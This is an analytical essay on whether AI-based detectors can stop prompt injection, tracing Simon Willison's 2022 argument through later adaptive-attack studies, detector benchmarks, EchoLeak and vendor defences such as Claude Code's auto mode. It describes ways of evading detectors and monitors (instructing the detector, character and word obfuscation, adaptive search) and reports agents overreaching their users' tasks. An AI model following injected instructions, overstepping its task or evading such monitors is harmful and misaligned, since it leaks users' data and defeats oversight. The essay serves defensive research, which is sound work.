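# Simon Willison's "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI": the 2022 argument and how it held up

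## The 2022 argument against using AI to detect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the software will pass to the model, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or the user's. On 17 September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison published a blog post, *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, in which he argued that developers could not reliably stop the attack by using more AI to detect it. Willison co-created Django, a framework for building websites, and founded Datasette, a tool for publishing data, as the analyst firm RedMonk notes in an interview with him. He had named prompt injection five days earlier. Others coined the term independently, according to an article in The Economist that Willison (2025) quotes in *Why AI systems might never be secure*.

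### How the attack works

Willison's example in those first posts was a translation service. In 2022 a developer could build one on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, with a single line of English telling it to translate the following text into French. The program added the user's text to that line and sent both to the model as one string. Riley Goodside, whose experiments prompted Willison to write, typed a sentence that told the model to disregard its directions and output a taunt, and it did. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's line that the text might contain tricks the model must ignore, but GPT-3 output the same taunt.

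A rude translation harms nobody, but prompt injection is more dangerous when the target is an agent, a language model that can use tools, for example to send email. Willison often gives the example of an assistant that reads its owner's inbox, where a stranger has sent a message asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker only writes something the assistant will later read and never interacts with it directly.

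In March 2024 Willison wrote a post distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model produce what its maker forbids. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the software joins trusted text to untrusted text. The difference matters for a detector, a model that classifies text or actions as safe or unsafe. A jailbreak often asks for something plainly objectionable, and a detector can learn to recognise such requests. The request to forward the sales figures is an ordinary sentence that would be legitimate if the owner typed it, and only its origin makes it an attack. Willison therefore warned readers against trying to stop prompt injection by buying a product trained on jailbreaks, though he granted that the two overlap and that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection.

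### The case against detection

Willison's post of 17 September discusses three proposals he kept hearing. A developer could run a classifier over the incoming text and reject anything that looked like an attack, or run one over the output and return an error if the model appeared to have gone wrong. The developer could also keep a single model and reword the prompt, for example by putting the instruction after the untrusted text. Willison agreed that it is easy to think of a case where each of these works, but he thought it was often just as easy to think of a counter-attack.

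Willison's favourite counter-attack came from Marco Buono, who wrote a prompt that explained prompt injection to a language model, showed it the log of one translation job, and asked whether an injection had taken place. The input in that log had hijacked the translator, and the output was plainly not a translation. But the input also asked the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector answered that no injection had taken place. A language model has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so the text can manipulate the detector too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the detectors that vendors now sell as guardrails.

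One success against a general-purpose model from 2022 shows only that the trick is possible. A small classifier trained only to output a score doesn't follow instructions, so Buono's sentence would not obviously affect it. The attacker would have to search for wording that the classifier scores as harmless, which is a different task and may take longer.

Willison also objected to false positives, harmless text that a detector blocks. In the 2000s, attackers planted scripts in the comment sections of websites, and many site owners responded by stripping out anything that looked like an HTML tag, which left them with forums where nobody could discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate articles about prompt injection, including Willison's own. This objection weakens as detectors get better at telling a quoted attack from a live one, but it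 doesn't disappear, because a developer who tunes a detector to catch more attacks will usually block more harmless text.

Willison also wrote that if a defence leaves even a 1% gap, attackers will find it. Nobody can check that the gap has closed, he argued, because nobody fully understands what a large language model will do with a given input. The day before, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) had called this a problem of provability, because some unforeseen phrasing might still defeat his defences however many automated tests he ran. Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever they move to a new version of the model.

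In a May 2023 talk, Willison summed this up in the slogan that in application security "99% is a failing grade", and added that security based on probability "is no security at all". The second claim is too strong. An attacker always has a tiny chance of guessing an encryption key, but banks still rely on encryption because cryptographers can calculate how small that chance is. Nobody can do that calculation for a detector. The black-box reason therefore supports the argument better than the point about probability does, and it would still apply to a detector that gave the same answer every time.

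### SQL injection and the remedy Willison wanted

Willison used SQL injection, an older attack on databases, as his standard of comparison throughout. A program that looks up a user may build its query, in the database language SQL, by pasting the typed username into a command. A malicious "username" can end the quotation it sits in and add its own command, such as one that deletes the table. Parameterized queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder, and the database fixes the command's structure before the username fills the placeholder. The database then treats the username purely as a value, whatever it contains. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern, which they sum up as "detection lost and structure won", in the cures for several old vulnerabilities.

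Willison said the only approach he would trust was a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input to language models. He sketched a request to GPT-3 with a separate field for each, which the model would treat independently. OpenAI already offered an editing interface with roughly this structure, but injections placed in its input field still worked. Willison suspected that a model that enforced the separation would be very hard to build, reasoning that vendors knew about the problem and would have fixed it already if that were easy.

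Willison's later notes on the posts are gloomier. In April 2023 he wrote that separate parameters looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture. In August 2024 he added that most vendors now offered a system prompt, a separate slot for the developer's instructions, but that it had not proved fully reliable. One explanation, from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), is that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label. Researchers have also tried to train the separation into the model. *StruQ* (Chen, 2024) described a system that puts prompt and data in different channels and uses a model trained to ignore any instruction in the data channel. It did much better than ordinary models against the attacks of the time. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks, which the attacker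 revises repeatedly against the particular defence, later succeeded nearly every time on one benchmark.

By December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Security engineers who treat prompt injection as another SQL injection will therefore wait for a fix that may never come. David C proposes that they treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused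 deputy, but David C argues that they can't fix this one and should therefore limit what it can do.

Willison's analogy is therefore right about the cause of prompt injection but wrong about the likely cure. In both attacks a developer pastes a stranger's text into a command, but the fix for SQL injection depends on a grammar that natural language lacks. Willison had largely conceded this by April 2023. His case against detectors is somewhat stronger, since David C lists detection among several attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. But Willison's standard of proof becomes harder to apply. If no complete fix is coming, a developer cannot wait for one and has to ask how much harm a successful attack could do.

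In 2022, Willison wrote that perhaps nobody need care if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. AI filtering might be adequate for an application that accepts only a controlled subset of language, and defences that work 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications. A human could also approve the dangerous steps. He thought some systems should not be built until a robust solution exists.

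### What a 1% gap amounts to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 99% in 500.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
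|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

When the chance p that an attempt succeeds is small, the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and roughly 6,900 at 0.01%. If a detector lets through a tenth as many attacks, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That helps considerably if attempts are expensive or conspicuous, but only a little if a script can send them overnight.

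Attempts may not be independent, and that can help the defender. Someone who resends the same message to a detector that always gives the same answer gains nothing after the first try. Targets also differ. If most are nearly immune and a few are vulnerable, the average attempt may succeed 1% of the time while all the successes fall on the vulnerable few, and persistence against the rest gains little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that roughly fit this pattern. The security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. (The match with the 63% in the table is a coincidence, since the starting rates differ.) Gray Swan was testing the model's own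 resistance rather than a separate detector, but the same reasoning applies to both. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that defenders can spot the early attempts.

It can also fail in the attacker's favour. A person who studies each refusal before trying again has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Attacks also spread. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and within a day or so users were adapting one another's successful injections. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, the 1% is a set of wordings that get through, and anyone who finds one can reuse it until the defender patches it. If a developer measured the 1% with a static test, which is a fixed list of known attacks, the figure applies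 only to that list, and a real attacker does not pick from the list at random.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, for similar reasons. In June 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about a public challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.05% (three divided by the number of attempts). This bound applies only to attackers like those who took part. Willison accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but he still saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker and would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

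### Two objections

People often tell Willison that no security fix is perfect, so a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having. He replied in June 2025 that the premise is false, because parameterized queries, correctly applied, protect his systems completely against SQL injection. If he makes a mistake in applying them, he can fix it and be fully protected again (Willison, 2025).

Willison is right about parameterized queries, but they helped less in practice than his reply suggests. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of compromises and leaks. Still, when a developer misuses parameterized queries, the developer knows what to repair, whereas a detector can miss an attack even when everyone has done their job. The developer can then retrain the detector, but another gap of unknown size remains. This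 does not answer the more modest objection that an imperfect layer is better than none. Spam filters, for example, are useful even though they miss some spam. Willison accepts as much for systems with little to lose in his remark about 95% defences.

*Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers* (The Economist, 2025) went further that September, arguing that AI engineers should work with safety margins and error rates instead of treating each vulnerability as an error to fix once and for all. It compared language models to the iron of Victorian engineers, who could not trust their material and so overbuilt. Many of their bridges still stand. AI engineers could likewise use a stronger model than the task needs, since stronger models are harder to trick, and cap the number of queries a system takes from outside. The article also recommended designing systems to fail safely,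 so that one with access to secrets does not hold "the keys to the kingdom".

Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed with this as a description of building on language models but rejected it for security. An adversary, unlike the load on a bridge, looks for weak points, and will find an attack that has a 1% chance of getting through. For the systems the newspaper had in mind, which combine private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, he thought the only reliable course was to remove one of the three, usually the last.

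The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, because The Economist's safety margins work in different ways. A stronger model lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, but the attacker can respond by making more attempts. A cap on queries limits the number of attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker held to ten tries succeeds less than one time in ten, provided he cannot open more accounts. Withholding the keys changes neither the success rate nor the number of attempts, but it reduces what an attacker gains from a success. Willison's reply is a strong objection to relying on a better model, but it has little force against withholding the keys, which resembles his own advice. Ordinary code can enforce the query cap and the access limits, and the wording of a prompt can't override them.

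### A weak claim and a strong one

Willison's post makes two claims. The weaker one is that AI detection gives no guarantee. His black-box argument supports this directly, and the failure to build an enforced boundary inside the model adds further support. The stronger one is that the whole idea of using language models to protect language models is "fundamentally flawed", and that adding more AI "is not the right way to go".

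Narisetty and colleagues make the same distinction. They defend "no guarantee" as a structural conclusion but don't claim that detectors and similar defences always fail, since some limit the success rate of attacks that do not adapt and can serve as one layer among several. The strong claim needs evidence that the 2022 post could not supply. Buono's trick was one example, the harm from false positives varies with the detector, and the arithmetic depends entirely on p. If p stays very low against determined attackers, a detector is a useful layer, though it guarantees nothing. If attackers can push p close to 1 with modest effort, as later tests did with several published detectors, then a developer who relies on a detector gets very little protection, and Willison's harsher wording is fair.

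## Laboratory tests of AI detectors

A typical detector is a small classifier. Its developer takes a pretrained language model, often one from the BERT family with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and trains it further on a mix of known attacks and harmless text. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold, commonly 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed attacks.

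### Why a static test flatters a detector

Developers usually evaluate these classifiers with static tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, draws its attacks from six fixed types and gives the attacker no feedback. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but their attacks often resemble the detector's training examples, and nobody rewrites the attacks that fail.

A detector can score much higher merely because the test resembles its training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on several benchmarks, including BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents read calendars, bank records and messages. Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless text. PIGuard, an openly available detector, then caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those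 in AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the exact attacks in Liu's test were among them, but the same generator had produced both sets, and both were planted in the same kinds of document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a related finding that standard test splits inflate a common accuracy measure by several points compared with tests on a dataset entirely absent from training.

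PIGuard benefited very little from having seen an attack's wording in training when the attack appeared in a different context. Its training data included 53 of 62 attack instructions from a third benchmark, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in a simulated shop's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with a familiar instruction and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. The best detector on agent data, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on text in the format that agents read, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. It caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the product records. Liu treats these figures as upper bounds because no attacker was adapting to the detector.

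### Disguising a known attack

An attacker can take an attack that the detector recognises and change how it looks. Hackett, Birch and colleagues tried this on six detection systems in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (April 2025). Twelve of their techniques changed the characters, for example by substituting look-alike letters or adding invisible characters, in ways that a large language model can often still read. Eight were published algorithms that find the words that most influence a classifier's verdict, then misspell them or replace them with near-synonyms. The evasion rates below are the share of altered injections that the detector classified as harmless, averaged over the techniques in each family.

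| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | Evasion by changing characters | Evasion by changing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 59% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84% | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.9% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 99% | 88% | 15% |

The sixth system, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, detects only jailbreaks. The two families of techniques evaded it 73% and 65% of the time, and one character technique evaded detection 100% of the time.

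Meta's detector was nearly perfect on unaltered attacks and withstood the word changes, but it missed most attacks with altered characters, a weakness that testing on unaltered attacks did not reveal. Azure Prompt Shield and the first Protect AI model missed many undisguised attacks, so their high evasion rates may partly reflect weak detection in general. A disguised attack must also still work on the model behind the detector. Hackett and colleagues checked this, but they call for more rigorous measurements. Character changes are probably easier to defend against than word changes, since ordinary code can strip invisible characters and replace look-alikes with the usual ones before the detector processes the text.

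Azure Prompt Shield returned only a verdict, with no score that attackers could use as a guide. Hackett and colleagues instead used a downloaded copy of Protect AI's second model to find which words mattered, then changed those words before sending the text to Azure. This improved the results of seven of the eight word-changing algorithms on injections, though the best result rose only from 70% to 73%. Hiding the score gives some protection, but attackers can partly get around this by using a similar detector of their own.

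### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the most extensive adaptive test. Its fourteen authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

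Only four of the 12 defences were conventional detectors. Three others reworded or rearranged the prompt, and three trained the model to resist attacks. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, detect injections using a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a language model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspect text. It raises an alarm if the model fails, since failure suggests that the model followed instructions in the text instead. The attackers found text that redefined the task but still let the model repeat the key, and they bypassed the defence in every case.

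The automated attacks all worked in a loop, proposing an attack, trying it on the defended system, scoring the result and revising. Against some defences the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model trains on its own successes, and against one they also used gradients, which measure how small changes to the text affect the model. Against the four detectors they used a search in which one language model wrote variants of an attack and another rated them from 1 to 10. The more promising variants informed the next round, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The attacker saw the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The researchers assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much computing power it would take.

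These are the results on AgentDojo when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the agent:

| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

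Compared with using no detector, Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the static attack. Against the adaptive attacker, the detectors lowered the success rate by 6 to 29 percentage points and raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, counting only scenarios in which the search succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack even without a detector. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a detector, and the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 49% with PIGuard and 75% with Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

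The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but were not told whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of people trying separately have an advantage over a single run of a search.

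They also found that their attacks got past combinations of several detectors, though they give no success rates for these. If the detectors made independent mistakes, the combined miss rate would be the product of their individual miss rates, and so much lower. But classifiers trained on similar collections of attacks are likely to miss the same ones.

An attacker would not normally see a commercial detector's score, so the 90% figure does not predict results against deployed systems. However, anyone can download Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard and practise attacks on a private copy. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the 12 defences, because they attacked them on different benchmarks. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a larger defence.

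### Why the successful attacks look harmless

These classifiers don't follow instructions, so Marco Buono's trick of telling the detector what to report cannot explain these failures. Many of the texts that got past them didn't look like attacks but like routine office notes, such as a new company policy or a step that must come before the user's request. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot flag such texts, especially out of context, without many more false positives.

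This problem is more fundamental than disguised characters. As with the emailed request for sales figures, the text is an attack only because of where it came from. A classifier given only the words cannot determine that, so more training examples won't help.

Liu also tested whether seeing the user's request might help detectors. Two general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received the request along with each tool output, and judged whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised classifiers. One small classifier that could also take in the user's request flagged harmless text much more often when given it, although its developer had not documented that use. Liu tried only one prompt for the two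 general-purpose models, so a better prompt or a larger model might do better.

### What false positives cost an agent

The last column of the table above indirectly measures false positives, since a blocked tool output can stop a legitimate task. With Protect AI or PIGuard, the agent completed about half as many harmless tasks as before. With Prompt Guard 2, it completed almost as many as before.

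Liu measured false positives directly on the same benchmark and found the same pattern. At their default thresholds, Protect AI's second model flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, PIGuard 29.5% and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 0.6%. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, the three detectors would have interrupted 69%, 60% and 2% of tasks, respectively. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Across all fifteen detectors and both agent benchmarks, false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. Tests on ordinary prose did not predict these rates. Protect AI's second model flagged about 1% of business emails, compared with nearly a third of AgentDojo's outputs.

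Willison's 2022 objection about false positives therefore applies strongly to some detectors and hardly at all to others. PIGuard resisted the adaptive search best, but it was also one of the two detectors that blocked the most legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

### Role confusion and the missing boundary

A label might reveal who wrote an instruction when the wording cannot. Chat software already marks each passage with a role, such as user or tool, and developers train models to treat text from tools as information only. Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label. They tested how much the label affects a model's response.

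In one experiment, researchers forged passages in the style of a model's private reasoning and placed them in the user's message beside a harmful request. The forgeries succeeded 61% of the time on average across six OpenAI models. When a second model rephrased each forgery to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones as long as the style was right. Because the user supplied the text, these were jailbreaks in Willison's sense, so the drop doesn't measure how restyling would affect an ordinary injection.

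In a further experiment, this time on injections, Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate how strongly the model represented the command as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this estimate was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a separate test on four models, text written in a user's style but labelled as tool output still registered as user text, with average probe readings of 76% to 88%.

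The label is therefore one clue among several, and the attacker controls the others, whereas a parameterized query enforces the boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to separate the two has not enforced that boundary either. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in its data, and Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the roles further apart. They suggest that a detector could look for mismatches between a passage's label and its probe reading. It would not depend on recognising an attack's wording, but they have not tested one.

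### Detectors built on current models

Large models are better detectors than most of the 2025 classifiers, but they still raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested sixteen models on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of the attacked pages but also flagged 14% to 15% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of the clean pages but caught a little under 80% of the attacks. A classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on other pages from the same collection, did better than either on raw HTML, catching 98% of attacks and flagging 1.35% of clean pages. Liu's warning about testing on familiar material applies to that result.

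The test probably overstates how well the large models perform, too. A live page entered the collection only if an AI classifier or a keyword pattern flagged it and three large models then confirmed that it held an injection. Each model voted twice, and at least four of the six votes had to be yes. The data therefore contains few attacks that such models tend to miss.

One result favours using a separate detector. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working as an agent, the same model had flagged the page containing it when asked only to classify the page. A model can evidently recognise an attack and still follow it while doing another task, so a dedicated check would stop some attacks that the agent would not.

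Chen and colleagues then put their small classifier in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times. The original injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks without the detector and 1.4% with it. These rates rose to 79% and 60% after eight attempts, and to 94% and 84% after 64. The detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%. The attacker's search used feedback from the agent's behaviour, so the failure is harder to attribute to unrealistic access to the detector's score. As in the 2025 finding, the detector slowed the attacker but stopped few of the persistent attacks, even though this classifier was newer and had far better training data.

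Chen and colleagues did not run such an attack on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as detectors. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence about other recent models. Its automated attacker revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked secrets with their default safety settings on. But these models had to protect themselves while answering an attacker, which is harder than classifying a text.

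A language model used as a detector can also follow instructions, so Buono's trick becomes possible again. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor of this type, and the adaptive attacks its developers tried against it had relatively low success rates. They credit the explicit markers that their prompt places around untrusted text. Spotlighting, one of the prompt-based defences in the 2025 study, also used markers, but adaptive attacks against it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Markers may be more effective in a monitor because its job is narrower than an agent's, but AgentWatcher's developers caution that defending against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

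## AI defences in shipped products and the vendors' case for them

Companies that sell agents accept the weaker of Willison's two claims, that AI detection gives no guarantee, but dispute the stronger one. They argue that detectors, combined with models trained to ignore planted instructions, lower the risk enough to ship a useful product.

### OpenAI's layers and Willison's response

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, then said that to protect users OpenAI had run extensive simulated attacks, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping guardrails and built new systems to detect and block attacks. He still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on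 it.

In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) welcomed the admission but said the remark about adversaries was why he did not trust guardrails. He also worried that "defence in depth", the security term for layering protections, would create a false sense of security.

Willison did like OpenAI's ability to watch its whole user base for new attacks and block them quickly, though this comes too late for the first victims. He also approved of a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. But OpenAI advised people to use the logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and Willison thought it unfair to leave that judgement to users. Watch Mode was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user switched away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent did not pause.

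As with combined detectors, two layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. A detector and a trained model probably have fewer misses in common than two similar detectors do.

Fortune (2025) reported that by December OpenAI said prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses so the company can patch them before anyone exploits them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounted a demonstration in which this attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the next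 version of Atlas against attacks like this one.

Testing against an attacker that improves along with the product is better than testing against a fixed list of old attacks, but it still covers only what OpenAI's own attacker finds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than simple commands to override a prompt. The injections that evaded laboratory detectors by reading like routine office notes fit that description.

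### EchoLeak

Microsoft's defences had already failed in this way, through a flaw called EchoLeak. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that researchers at the security company Aim Labs could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The sender needed no access to the organisation, and the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved.

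Microsoft ran a classifier meant to stop injections before they reached the model, but the email evaded it. Reddy and Gujral also report this in *EchoLeak*. Ravia thinks such an email is inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect, and notes that good collections of real injections are scarce. Aim sells its own guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with existing ones.

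The attack also got past two controls in ordinary code, a filter on links and a restriction on which sites the page could contact. Deterministic controls can therefore have gaps too, but an engineer can read the rules to see what they permit.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz notes that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers.

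Copilot was still vulnerable after the patch. In July 2026 Willison described Håkon Måløy's finding that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot copy those instructions into other documents, which then spread them further. Microsoft had been given 144 days to respond, but no mitigation yet covered the full class of attack.

### Superagent's reply to the 2022 post

Alan Zabihi, who runs Superagent, which sells AI defences for agents, answered Willison's post in *Three years later* (September 2025). He grants that Willison was "mostly right at the time", when developers relied on crude classifiers or asked GPT-3 to act as a guard. He argues that developers now have small models trained only for defence, which can be retrained as new attacks appear and can learn what is normal for a particular customer. Zabihi recommends using them to check inputs, tool calls and outputs, and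 logging every decision. He concedes that such a system will "never be 100 percent secure" but thinks it can get close, and he notes that traditional software isn't perfectly secure either.

Zabihi gives no attack success rates, so readers can't tell from his article what he means by "close". Training a model only for defence is not enough, because the four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated a month later were also specialised. Superagent's model was not among them, and Zabihi says it reasons about intent instead of matching patterns. Frequent retraining shortens the time an attack keeps working, but only once somebody has noticed the attack. Zabihi's point about learning from each customer has better support, since Liu found that the best detector on agent data was trained on text in the format that agents read.

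His most promising suggestion is to check tool calls. A detector given both the owner's request and the agent's next action can compare them, which isn't possible with only a stranger's email.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic built such a check into Claude Code, its coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, skip this review.

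Auto mode also uses a probe to scan the web pages, files and command output that the agent reads, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The second model, which reviews the agent's actions and was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives only those actions and the user's messages. If a web page tells the agent to upload a file of passwords, the second model sees an upload that the user never requested, without seeing the page's instructions. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the second model to a bad decision.

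This design largely blocks Marco Buono's 2022 trick, which worked because the detector read the attacker's text. It doesn't isolate the reviewer completely, since a hijacked agent still writes the commands that the reviewer reads. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent might also get past the reviewer. The missing text also makes some actions harder to check. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

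The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking, then the same model reasons at more length about anything the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of agents overreaching, and 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
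|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but lets through more of the dangerous actions. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, which usually takes one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user. Willison's complaint about false positives is therefore weak here.

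The misses are more worrying. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. None of those cases involved an attacker; the agent went too far while carrying out the user's task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

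### Auto mode compared with human approval

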